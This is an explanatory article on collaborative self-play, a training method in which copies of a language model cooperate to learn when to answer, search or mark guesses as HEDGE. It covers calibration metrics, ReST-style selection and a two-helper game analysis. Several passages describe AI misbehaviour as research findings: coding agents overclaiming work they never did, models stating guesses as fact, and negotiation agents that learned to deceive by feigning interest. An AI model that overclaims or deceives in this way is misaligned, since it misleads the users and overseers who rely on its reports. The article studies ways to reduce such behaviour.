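# Collaborative self-play: teaching AI agents to report what they know and do not know

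## What would it mean for an AI agent to know what it knows?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run a search, do a calculation or ask another agent a question. People who rely on an agent need to know which of its answers are well supported and which are guesses, or they have to check them all. Collaborative self-play, a training method proposed in 2025, is meant to teach agents to mark the difference. Asked "Who is the author of The Girl?", an agent could answer from memory, search Wikipedia first, or offer a name and mark it as a guess. The best option depends on what the model learned in training and what Wikipedia contains, not just on the question.

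*Don't lie to your friends* (Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues, 2025) used this question in a prompt for an agent with a Wikipedia search tool. Of the five passages the tool returned, two describe Kulpreet Yadav, an Indian thriller writer whose novels include *The Girl Who Loved a Pirate*, and another describes Peter Leonard, who wrote *All He Saw Was The Girl*. The other two are about a 1957 German film and a newspaper columnist. None names the author of a book called simply *The Girl*. An agent that answers with the closest match from these passages will probably be wrong, but will appear to have evidence.

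Eisenstein and his co-authors at Google DeepMind proposed to train the necessary judgement indirectly. They put three copies of one language model in a team, gave two of them different search tools and the third none, and scored the team as a whole. The team gained credit for a correct final answer and lost a little for every search. The score did not reward hedging directly, but they reasoned that a copy which passes off a guess as knowledge misleads its teammate and lowers the whole team's score, so the copies should learn to mark guesses accurately. When tested alone after training, the model searched far less often than the same model with prompting only, at broadly similar accuracy on the kinds of question it had trained on, and its hedges more reliably marked questions it would have got wrong. A comparison method that labelled the right action directly produced somewhat better hedging,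 but its decisions about when to search carried over less well to unfamiliar question sets. All of these results come from one model of nine billion parameters and from short factual questions.

### Answering, searching, hedging, abstaining

Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from its trained weights, without looking anything up. A retrieval tool takes a query and returns passages from a collection, in this case Wikipedia or the abstracts of biomedical papers. A model hedges when it gives a best guess and marks it as uncertain, and it abstains when it declines to answer. Selective prediction means answering only when confidence is high enough. A reward is a number assigned to a finished attempt during training, which makes the model more likely to repeat attempts with high rewards. In self-play, copies of one model fill every role, and the model trains on data from their interactions.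 Chess and Go programs learned this way by playing against themselves, but in collaborative self-play the copies share one score.

The literature does not always distinguish hedging from abstaining. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of the subject, counts expressions of uncertainty as a form of abstention, and has a category of "partial abstention" for replies that decline to answer and then guess anyway. The distinction is worth keeping because abstaining deprives the listener of correct answers as well as wrong ones. If a model is 60% confident in each of a batch of answers, and 60% of them are correct, abstaining on the whole batch removes more correct answers than errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use this case to argue for hedging as a third option besides answering and declining, because the listener receives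 every answer with a warning and can decide which ones to check. Eisenstein and colleagues built the same preference into their prompts, which instruct the model never to reply that it does not know and to mark its best guess with the word HEDGE instead. Their agents therefore cannot abstain, although whoever receives a hedged answer can discard it.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) borrows a distinction from psychology between monitoring, which is assessing what one knows, and control, which is acting on that assessment. A model may do the first without the second, as when its internal probabilities track its errors quite well but its text always sounds equally certain. Yona and colleagues call a model confident in an answer if it would probably give the same answer when asked again, and uncertain if it would probably give a conflicting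 one, which anyone can test by repeating the question. Both definitions can be used without deciding whether the model is aware of anything. Here, an agent knows what it knows to the extent that its choice between answering, searching and hedging follows the chances that each will turn out well.

Yona and colleagues argue that an agent needs to judge its own memory even when it can look everything up with a search tool. Searching for everything is wasteful, and an agent that cannot weigh its memory against a retrieved passage will accept whatever the search returns, such as the five passages about girls and pirates.

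In the example, more than one book may have the title. If so, part of the uncertainty comes from the question itself, and no amount of knowledge would remove it. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatoric, and use "epistemic" for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge and that a search might reduce. A listener cannot tell from a single mark such as HEDGE which kind is present.

### Mistakes, overclaims and lies

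Suppose an agent gives the same wrong name for the author of *The Girl* every time it is asked. When it states that name confidently, it is wrong about the author but does not misreport its own certainty. Better reporting of uncertainty cannot correct this error, because the agent is not uncertain. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will remove them.

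Overclaiming is a different fault. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents and counts a final response as an overclaim when it asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Its standard example is an agent claiming to have read a file it never opened. The agent with the Wikipedia tool would overclaim if it replied that Wikipedia names Peter Leonard as the author of *The Girl* when the five passages in its context do not. The test compares the response with the agent's log, so it doesn't depend on what the agent intended, and it applies even if the answer later proves correct. Checking for hallucination usually means comparing a statement with a source text or the world.

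In question answering, there is often no log to check an agent's statements against. An agent that states a guess from memory as fact contradicts no record, but it still claims more than it knows. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard that covers this case, under which a statement is a negligent falsehood if contemporary AI systems should have been able to recognise it as unacceptably likely to be false. Stating a guess as fact can reasonably be treated as overclaiming in a wider sense, and collaborative self-play mainly trains against this, whatever the paper's title suggests about lying.

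*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe the statement. This follows the standard definition in philosophy, although several philosophers no longer think the intent to deceive is necessary, according to the article *Lying and Deception*. To lie about *The Girl*, the agent would have to believe one name is right and give another, intending the user to believe it. An agent could also lie about its confidence by calling an answer a guess when it would give the same answer every time.

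This definition is hard to apply because it depends on knowing what a model believes. Ren and colleagues ask a model neutral questions, with nothing pushing it towards falsehood, and treat its answer as its belief if the answer stays the same across repeated and related questions. If the answer varies, they record no belief. This rule is workable for well-known facts, but it fails at the edge of what a model knows, which is the subject here, because the model's answers vary there. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty has no operational definition when researchers lack insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

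Evans and colleagues also worried about "strategic delusion". If a system gains by stating a falsehood and is checked only on whether its statements match its beliefs, it has an incentive to acquire the false belief. They therefore preferred to ask for truthfulness, meaning that statements match the world, over honesty, meaning that statements match beliefs. This makes sense for claims about birds or poverty rates, but it helps less with "I am guessing", which is a claim about the speaker. The only practical way to check such a claim is to take many answers the speaker marked as guesses and count how many were right.

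It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model's wrong answer is a mistaken belief or a guess. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) hypothesizes that when a commonly used model answers a general-knowledge question wrongly, it is more likely making something up than reporting a false belief it has learned. If that is right, most wrong answers come with some internal sign of uncertainty, which training could teach the model to report. Yona and colleagues are less hopeful, and cite several studies in which models made factual errors with high internal confidence. How much any training method can achieve depends on how common each kind of error is.

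Some misleading replies fit none of these descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) holds that a lie requires a statement, so nobody can lie by omission. Smyth and colleagues therefore use a separate label for agents that don't mention a gap in their work but never claim that the work is complete. They still class such replies as misleading.

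### Why nobody can write the right answers in advance

Developers usually teach a language model a behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect examples of good responses and train the model to make similar responses more likely. An example of a good translation can be used to train any model to translate. Examples of when to express doubt can't be reused across models in this way, because the right response depends on what each model knows.

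The prompts of Eisenstein and colleagues happen to show that the right action depends on the model. Their example of a confident answer names a figure with three sides as "a triangle", and their example of a hedge offers "a endecagon" as a guess for a figure with eleven sides. The hedge is correct for a model that is unreliable on the names of polygons. A stronger model will name the eleven-sided figure every time, and training on this example would teach it to hedge unnecessarily. A third example demonstrates a search for the starting center of the Denver Nuggets basketball team, where the right action depends on the date as well as the model.

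Yona and colleagues call the general problem the bootstrapping paradox. Models trained only on internet text rarely express doubt, because the text is mostly written in an authoritative tone, so they have to learn how to phrase a hedge from examples. But a set of examples is fixed, while the correct label for each question depends on what the model knows, which changes during training. A wrong label trains the model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows, or to answer confidently about one it doesn't. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions somebody obscure, which would look much like self-knowledge on a test full of obscure people.

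A partial solution is to label the training data using the model's own performance. Developers sample the model's answers, check them against a key, and train it to answer where it was right and to hedge where it was wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues used a version of this, which they call action supervision, as their comparison method. It removes the need for humans to guess what the model knows, but somebody must still specify the right action for each skill separately, with one rule for when to hedge and another for when to search, and gather data for each. The researchers argue that collaborative self-play could replace all of these rules with a single score for the team.

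### Measuring confidence

Checking whether such training has worked requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgement of whether the answer was correct, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The score may come from the probability that the model assigns to its own words, from a stated figure such as "80% sure", or from behaviour such as hedging. These measures can disagree within one model, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others. Even a choice between answering and hedging has a graded score behind it, since the model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. Developers seldom publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark scores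 but no measurement of calibration.

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct at that confidence, or P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, add that calibration matters more when the listener is another agent, because that agent acts on the number automatically and a consistently high number biases everything downstream. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one groups the answers by confidence and averages the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighting each gap by the size of the group.

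Calibration alone is a weak requirement. A model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong 30%. That requires ranking quality, which is how well confidence orders correct answers above wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half, as in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026). A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

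The Brier score depends on both properties. It is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers, where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The last measure, accuracy at a given coverage, describes selective prediction directly. It is the share of correct answers when only a given fraction of the answers, those with the highest confidence, is kept.

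A hypothetical agent's answers to ten questions illustrate how the measures work. The agent gives a confidence of 0.9 on five questions and gets four right. It gives 0.6 on the other five and gets only one right.

For the Brier score, the four right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the wrong one contributes 0.81, for a sum of 0.85. At 0.6, the right answer contributes 0.16 and the four wrong ones contribute 0.36 each, for a sum of 1.60. The total is 2.45, and dividing by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.245. For AUROC, the five right and five wrong answers form 25 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the two are tied in eight, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in one. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 20 out of 25, or 0.80. Accuracy on the more confident half is four out of five, or 80%, compared with 50% for all ten.

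If the agent keeps the same answers but reports 0.8 confidence instead of 0.9, and 0.2 instead of 0.6, each confidence level matches the share of those answers that are correct. The table also includes a third agent, which gives the same ten answers but reports 0.5 confidence in each.

| Confidence given | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
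| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.245 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.5 throughout | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% (a half picked at random) |

Restating the confidences lowers the Brier score by about a third but doesn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stays the same. The agent that always reports 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidences are useless for sorting the answers. The first agent's confidences sort the answers well but are badly inflated. The two agents have almost the same Brier score, so anyone who saw only that score would think they were equally good.

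The gain from restating required no change in the agent. A user who knew its record could have made the correction by reading 0.9 as 0.8 and 0.6 as 0.2. Such a correction can't improve the ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking deserves more attention. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking measures less useful for deployment, because users need a number they can take at face value. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to move away from calibration error, because it averages over all the answers and can hide how poorly a model separates its good answers from its bad ones. Which property matters more depends on the use. An agent choosing between two colleagues' answers needs to know only which is more reliable, while an agent deciding whether to search again needs to know how reliable its current answer is.

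If an agent's confidence does not separate its correct answers well from its errors, abstaining when confidence is low discards many correct answers. In the invented case, dropping the five less confident answers removes four of the five errors and loses only one of the five correct answers. But Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting its error rate to 5% by abstaining meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. Published AUROC values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, and even at 0.85 the loss is about 28%. The loss drops below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they had not seen any method reach on questions that depend heavily on knowledge.

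## How does collaborative self-play train an agent?

Collaborative self-play makes its own training data. The team answers a question, and a program compares the final answer with a known correct one. The model then trains on the exchanges that went well.

### Three roles for one model

In the team that Eisenstein and colleagues built, the copy without tools is the asker, which receives the question and gives the final answer. The other two are helpers. One can search Wikipedia, and the other can search abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The copies differ only in their tools and prompts.

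Each prompt lists the actions the agent can take, gives worked examples and ends with the question. The Wikipedia helper's prompt describes its collection as passages about famous people, locations and historical events. The model can use only this description and what it has learned in training to judge whether a search will help. The asker's prompt doesn't offer search, but it lets the asker put the question to its "friends", which is where the paper's title comes from.

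On every turn the model produces one action and a piece of text to go with it.

| Action | Open to | Accompanying text | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASK | Asker | The question, copied | The helpers take their turns |
| SEARCH | Helpers | The question, copied | The same helper continues, with the retrieved passages in its prompt |
| ANSWER | All three | A short answer | Control returns to the asker, or the rollout ends if the asker gave the answer |
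| HEDGE | All three | A short guess | The same as for ANSWER |

The model first samples an action from the probabilities it gives to the permitted actions, then writes the text. Those probabilities measure how likely the model is to search or hedge on any question. The software copies the question into every search, so the model can learn when to search but not how to write better queries.

A program called the orchestrator decides which agent acts next and assembles that agent's prompt. It follows fixed rules, so any change in how the agents interact during training comes from the model. When the asker issues ASK, the orchestrator puts the asker on a stack, a list from which the latest entry is removed first, and sends the question to both helpers. Once they have replied, it removes the asker from the stack and lets it act again. The stack would also allow a helper to consult another agent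 before replying, but helpers cannot ask anyone in these experiments. The rollout ends when the asker answers or hedges and the stack is empty.

Each helper's reply appears in the asker's prompt under the label FRIEND_ANSWER or FRIEND_HEDGE, depending on whether the helper chose to answer or hedge. The labels don't reveal which helper wrote which reply, so the asker can't learn to trust the Wikipedia agent on history and the PubMed agent on medicine. In one published prompt, the question is which fields of DNA sequencing use Bloom filters, a compact way of storing data. The asker sees an answer that names two uses and a hedge that names four different ones, and must choose between them using only the labels and its own memory.

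### The Eiffel Tower, turn by turn

Eisenstein and colleagues illustrate a rollout with a question about the primary source of iron for the Eiffel Tower. Agent A is the asker, and Agents B and C are the helpers.

1. Agent A issues ASK. The orchestrator puts A on the stack and passes the question to B and C.
2. Agent B issues SEARCH. The tool returns a passage which says that the iron came from the Forges de Pompey, near Nancy, and B keeps control.
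3. Agent B, with the passage now in its prompt, issues ANSWER and gives "Forges de Pompey".
4. Agent C receives the question without B's reply. It doesn't search. It issues HEDGE, with the guess that the iron came from Australia.
5. Agent A takes control again. Its prompt now holds the question, B's reply marked as an answer and C's reply marked as a hedge. It issues ANSWER and gives "Forges de Pompey", which ends the rollout.

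Agent C's guess is wrong, but the asker can see from the label that it may be. If C had issued ANSWER, the asker would have received two confident replies that contradicted each other. Agent C also saved the team a search in a collection that was unlikely to cover the question.

### One score for the whole team

A finished rollout receives a single reward:

reward = F1(final answer, reference answer) − δ × (number of searches)

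F1 measures how much the words of two answers overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Forges de Pompey" and the asker replies "Pompey", precision is 1 and recall is one third, so F1 is 0.5. The symbol δ is the effort penalty. The count includes searches by every agent, but asking adds no penalty.

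With a penalty of 0.01, the Eiffel Tower rollout earns 0.99. It would have earned 0.98 if C had searched as well, and 1 if the asker had given the right name without anyone searching.

The formula has no term for an individual hedge, an individual search or a helper's accuracy. Agent C's wrong guess and Agent B's correct answer both receive 0.99 because they belong to the same rollout. The asker's choice between ANSWER and HEDGE on the last turn doesn't affect the reward either, because the formula compares only the words of the answer with the reference. A helper's hedge can affect the reward only by changing the asker's final answer. A search can do the same, and it also affects the reward through its penalty.

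Eisenstein and colleagues kept the penalty low so that it would act as a tie-breaker. If the model always knows the answer from memory, every approach scores 1 before the penalty, so the one without searches scores highest. If memory gives the right answer half the time and a search would raise that to 90%, searching adds 0.4 to the average score and the penalty subtracts 0.01.

### Keeping good rollouts without rewarding luck

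Training uses a variant of reinforced self-training (ReST). *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) introduced the original method and tested it on machine translation. A model generated several translations of each sentence, a separate learned model scored them, and the algorithm fine-tuned the translator on those that scored above a threshold. The algorithm repeated the fine-tuning with higher thresholds, then had the improved translator generate a new batch. Because each step trains on a fixed set of examples, ReST takes less computation than methods that generate and update continually, and developers can inspect the examples for signs that the model is exploiting the scoring.

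Gulcehre and colleagues noted that a threshold can favour risky behaviour in settings where chance affects the outcome, but they set the problem aside because they treated translation as deterministic. The problem also arises in question answering, because a model can reach the right answer by guessing. If a model guesses "Forges de Pompey" in reply to a question about the Eiffel Tower, training on that rollout teaches it the answer to that question and also teaches it to guess on questions of that type. Only the guessing carries over to new questions, where it will usually fail.

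Eisenstein and colleagues therefore changed how the algorithm selects its examples. One round works as follows:

1. The current model plays out many rollouts for each question, 32 in their experiments.
2. The algorithm groups the rollouts by action sequence and ignores the words. The Eiffel Tower rollout belongs to the group ASK, SEARCH, ANSWER, HEDGE, ANSWER.
3. It averages the rewards within each group and picks the group with the highest mean.
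4. If that mean does not exceed a threshold, which they set at 0.1, the question contributes nothing to this round.
5. Otherwise, the algorithm keeps the single best rollout from the chosen group.
6. It splits this rollout into one training example per turn. Each example pairs the prompt an agent saw with the action and text it produced, so the Eiffel Tower rollout yields five.
7. The model trains on the examples from all the questions, and the next round starts with the newly trained model.

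Training ran for three rounds. An invented example for one question, with a penalty of 0.01, shows why the grouping matters. In four rollouts, one helper searches and the team answers correctly three times. In four others, nobody searches, both helpers guess, and the team answers correctly once.

| Group | Rewards | Mean | Best single rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One helper searches | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
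| Both helpers guess | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

An algorithm that kept the single best rollout would choose the lucky guess, which earned 1, over the best search, which earned 0.99. The effort penalty makes a correct guess always score higher than a correct search. An algorithm that compares the mean rewards of guesses and searches chooses the searches.

Suppose each guess has a one-in-four chance of being right and the search rewards stay the same. With four guesses, the best single rollout is a lucky guess 68% of the time, but the guessing group has the higher mean only about 5% of the time. With sixteen guesses, at least one is right 99% of the time, and the chance that their mean exceeds the search group's 0.74 is less than one in 20,000. Sampling more rollouts therefore makes selection by the single best rollout worse and selection by the mean more reliable.

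Averaging protects less against luck when a sequence is rare. The published algorithm sets no minimum group size, so a sequence that occurs once and happens to succeed has a mean of 1 and beats the searches in the table. With 32 rollouts and several possible sequences, some groups will be small. Even with averaging, luck also affects which words the model trains on. If guessing is the best available sequence for a question and its mean of 0.25 clears the threshold, the algorithm keeps the guess that happened to be right. This does less harm if the guess is labeled HEDGE, because the model then learns a correct answer together with a warning.

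The same difficulty arises elsewhere in reinforcement learning. In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster (2022) studied methods that train a model to imitate whatever preceded a high score. These methods can fail badly in games of chance, where a high score may reflect good luck. The proposed remedy also groups attempts and uses each group's average result, but an algorithm learns the groups, whereas collaborative self-play defines them by the sequence of actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) traces such failures to a mismatch between the test an attempt must pass to be imitated and the developer's goal. Eisenstein and colleagues want high average rewards across questions, and a group's mean reward is a much better test for that than the reward of its luckiest attempt.

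### Credit for individual turns

After the split into single turns, the model learns from each of the five Eiffel Tower turns as if it had contributed to the success, though some may not have. The asker might already have known about the Forges de Pompey, in which case C's hedge made no difference, but the model still learns to imitate it. The model also doesn't train directly on failures. If a false but confident reply misleads the asker, the rollout earns a low reward and will probably not reach the training data. The method relies on training over thousands of questions, where teams that hedge in the right places should succeed more often and so supply more of the examples.

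Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result, and some developers avoid it. According to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the developers of the Kimi K2.5 model trained only the agent that directs the others and froze the rest, partly because it was unclear which agents deserved the credit. Zarov and colleagues instead trained teams of up to nine agents on 147 kinds of task. The agents shared one set of weights and one reward, with no estimate of each agent's contribution. Average scores on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. A shared reward can therefore teach useful teamwork even in long tasks, although these benchmarks measure the quality of the work, not whether the agents reported their uncertainty accurately.

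Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, took the opposite approach and scored individual messages. Their agents, again copies of one model, each see part of a table of ratings and must agree on the option with the highest total. A program calculates the probability that each agent should give to the best option, given what that agent has seen and heard. It then values a message by how much the message reduces the team's "surprisal":

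surprisal = −Σ log₂ P(correct option | what agent i knows)

If one agent shares a rating that raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, each teammate's surprisal falls from two bits to one, so the message is worth two bits in total. An agent also gets credit for asking a question, based on what a truthful reply would be worth.

Chen and colleagues compared scoring each message with training in the same environment on the team's final result alone. Scoring the messages gave a higher total over seven unfamiliar collaboration tasks for each of three small models, so training on the team score alone leaves some of the available information unused. But their method needs a setting where a program can compute the value of each message, which is impossible for most questions people ask. It also needs many of the separate rules that Eisenstein and colleagues hoped to do without.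 A statement earns credit only if it is correct and the speaker had evidence for it, so a lucky guess earns nothing, and an invented rating incurs a penalty. Another rule protects agents who share accurate information that is misleading at first. The tests measured how well teams worked together, so they don't show whether such rewards would improve an agent working alone.

### Why the copies share weights

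Eisenstein and colleagues train a team of agents but keep only one after training, whereas most research on teams of agents aims to produce a better team. The roles share weights, so every example from every role trains the model they later deploy. If each role had its own model, the asker would have practised weighing other agents' replies, but one helper would have practised only with Wikipedia and the other only with PubMed.

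Sharing one model between agents also affects what it can learn from each example. In the Eiffel Tower rollout, B and C receive the same question, but the correct action to imitate is SEARCH for B and HEDGE for C. A single model can reproduce both only by using the tool description in its prompt. Separate models could learn a fixed habit for each tool without comparing its description with the question.

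When the trained model works alone, it receives a helper's prompt and chooses between ANSWER, HEDGE and SEARCH. It did the same job as a helper, but its reply now goes to a user instead of an asker. The change from working in a team to working alone is therefore fairly small, at least for short factual questions and familiar tools. However, a user who ignores the word HEDGE will gain nothing from it, and the training included no such user.

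Sharing weights also has a drawback. The copies have the same parametric knowledge, so they tend to be ignorant of the same things. One helper can know more than another only because they have different search tools.

### Earlier self-play in language

Researchers had trained language agents by self-play before, most often in a negotiation game. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two agents chat about how to divide a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items and earned points only for its own share. The agents first learned from 5,808 conversations between people, then practised by negotiating with each other. Two findings matter for collaborative self-play. When the researchers updated both agents, the conversations drifted away from human language, so they froze one agent and kept mixing human examples into the other's training. The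 agents also learned to deceive by feigning interest in an item that was worthless to them so they could concede it later. No one had designed this behaviour, which helped them because the two sides had different goals.

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) varied the players' goals in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*. Each agent's reward is X + λY, where X is its own points and Y is the other player's. With λ = 0 this is the original game, with λ = 1 the players share the same goal, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. Two copies of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, played 500 games per round, and the model trained on the dialogues that scored above average. After up to ten rounds, the mean score in the cooperative game (λ = 1) had risen from 0.7 to 12.1, where the highest possible average is 15. With human partners it rose from 4.6 to 11.6. In the fully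 opposed game (λ = −1), the model did not improve against an outside opponent.

Much of the cooperative gain came from learning to complete the game. The untrained copies reached a valid agreement in 6.8% of games and the trained copies in 91%, but Liao and colleagues found no sign that the model had learned negotiating tactics. Some of the improvement from collaborative self-play could likewise come from following the format and instructions more closely. Liao and colleagues selected dialogues by comparing each one with the average over all games, so a game with valuable items could be selected even when the players handled it poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues instead compare only rollouts for the same question, so easy questions cannot displace hard ones, provided that the team sometimes gets the hard ones right.

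Collaborative self-play updates all the copies at once, which Lewis and colleagues found they could not do. The language has less room to drift here because the agents exchange only copied questions and short answers under fixed labels, and the final answer must match a human reference. The meaning of the labels is less secure, because a team that used HEDGE for reliable answers and ANSWER for guesses would get the same reward, as long as the asker read the labels the same way. The reward encourages the agents to use the labels to separate good answers from bad ones, but the labels get their ordinary meanings from the prompt and from what the model had already learned about English.

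## When does the game reward an honest hedge?

Collaborative self-play does not reward hedging directly, so the model learns to hedge honestly only where honest hedges raise the team's score. Eisenstein and colleagues used a small mathematical game to work out when this happens. The game includes only the two helpers' choices, with no language model.

### The two-helper game

Both helpers receive the same question, and each picks one of two strategies without seeing what the other does. In strategy S, the helper searches and then replies with ANSWER. In strategy G, it guesses from memory and replies with HEDGE.

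A search by the first helper leads to the right answer with probability α₁, and a search by the second with probability α₂. A guess is right with probability β, which is the same for both helpers because they are copies with the same parametric knowledge. Each search carries a penalty of δ.

The asker follows a fixed rule, so it is not a player in this game. If one reply is an ANSWER and the other a HEDGE, the asker forwards the ANSWER. If both replies have the same label, it picks one at random. A helper's payoff is the probability that the team's final answer is right, minus δ if that helper searched.

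| | Second helper searches (S) | Second helper guesses (G) |
|---|---|---|
| First helper searches (S) | (α₁ + α₂)/2 − δ for each | α₁ − δ for the first, α₁ for the second |
| First helper guesses (G) | α₂ for the first, α₂ − δ for the second | β for each |

A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if neither helper can raise its own reward by changing its strategy while the other's stays the same. Training makes actions that earn more reward more frequent, so if one helper could do better by acting differently, training will tend to push it that way. The team's behaviour can therefore settle only at an equilibrium.

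Theorem 4.1 in the paper concerns the outcome (S, G), in which the helper with the better tool searches and the other hedges. With the helpers numbered so that α₁ is at least as large as α₂, the payoff table shows that (S, G) is the only equilibrium if two conditions hold:

1. α₁ − δ > β, so the better tool is worth its cost compared with guessing.
2. α₁ − α₂ > 2δ, so the better tool is clearly better than the other one.

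In the proof, the first helper does better by searching, whatever the second does. If the second guesses, searching raises the team's chance of success from β to α₁, which outweighs the penalty δ by the first condition. If both search, the asker receives two confident replies and chooses between them at random. The first helper's search then raises the chance of success from α₂ to the average of α₁ and α₂, and this gain of (α₁ − α₂)/2 exceeds δ by the second condition. Given that the first helper searches, the second does better by guessing and hedging. If it searched too, its weaker answer would replace the better one half the time, and it would also incur the penalty.

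The second condition is unnecessary if the weaker tool is not worth using, meaning that α₂ − δ < β. The second helper then always prefers to guess, so only the first helper might search.

### Three cases

The following cases all use β = 0.25 and δ = 0.1. Each cell gives the first helper's payoff and then the second's.

| Outcome | Tools right 80% and 30% of the time | 80% and 75% | 30% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
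| (S, S) | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.675, 0.675 | 0.15, 0.15 |
| (S, G) | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| (G, S) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.20, 0.10 |
| (G, G) | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Equilibria | (S, G) | (S, G) and (G, S) | (G, G) |

With tools at 80% and 30%, both conditions hold, and the agents divide the work as a designer would want. The Eiffel Tower question is an example, with Wikipedia as the strong tool and PubMed as the weak one.

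With tools at 80% and 75%, the second condition fails. If the second helper is already searching, the first would gain only 0.025 in accuracy by searching too, but would incur a penalty of 0.1. The team can therefore settle on the wrong division of labour, in which the helper with the worse tool does all the searching and the helper with the better one hedges, and neither can fix this alone. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random whether to search. The first searches about 76% of the time and the second about 86%, so usually both search and occasionally both guess.

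In the last case the better tool raises accuracy by only five percentage points, less than a search costs, so both helpers guess.

These results depend heavily on the penalty. At δ = 0.01, the value used for the Eiffel Tower rollout, the two conditions require the better tool to beat guessing by only one point and the other tool by only two. (S, G) is then the only equilibrium in all three cases. A low penalty therefore settles ties between searching and remembering, and also removes the equilibrium in which the wrong helper searches.

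### What kind of tools the team needs

Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that the tools must be effective and complementary. If no tool beats the model's memory, no helper has a reason to search, and if all the tools are equally good on every question, nothing determines which helper should search and which should hedge. The Wikipedia and PubMed tools they use meet both conditions. The rates depend on the question, so the Wikipedia helper has the high α on a question about monuments, and the PubMed helper probably has it on a question about enzymes. Each copy therefore gets practice in both positions.

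The paper's appendix extends the theorem to any number of helpers, n. The worst situation for the best-equipped helper is when all the others are searching. Its answer is then one of n confident replies, and adding it raises the team's accuracy by only 1/n of its lead over the others' average. Searching is its better choice in every situation if α₁ − δ > β and α₁ exceeds every other helper's rate by more than nδ. With five helpers and a penalty of 0.01, the second condition requires a lead of more than five percentage points.

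This requirement can be relaxed if each helper makes a fixed choice instead of randomising. When two or more helpers search, the least reliable of them would do better by hedging, because that saves δ and cannot lower the average quality of the confident replies. Only one helper therefore searches in equilibrium, and a lead of 2δ ensures that it is the best one, however large the team.

### Guessing and claiming to know

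The theorem does not directly address honesty, because a helper in this game can only search and answer or guess and hedge, so its label always matches its action. It cannot guess and then reply with ANSWER, which is the behaviour that collaborative self-play is supposed to discourage. Eisenstein and colleagues do not analyse that option, but it can be added to their game without changing anything else.

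Suppose a helper's guess is right 25% of the time. The table gives the team's chance of success for each label the helper could use, with the asker following the same rule as before.

| The friend's reply | The helper marks its guess HEDGE | The helper marks its guess ANSWER |
|---|---|---|
| ANSWER, right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| HEDGE, right 25% of the time | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| ANSWER, right 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.175 |

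The first row supports the intuition behind the method. When a helper overclaims against a well-informed friend, the asker has to choose at random between a good answer and a bad one, and success falls from 0.80 to 0.525. Neither label carries a penalty, so the helper has no reason to accept that loss. This argument assumes that the agents share an interest in a correct final answer, since a helper that gained from a wrong one would have a reason to overclaim.

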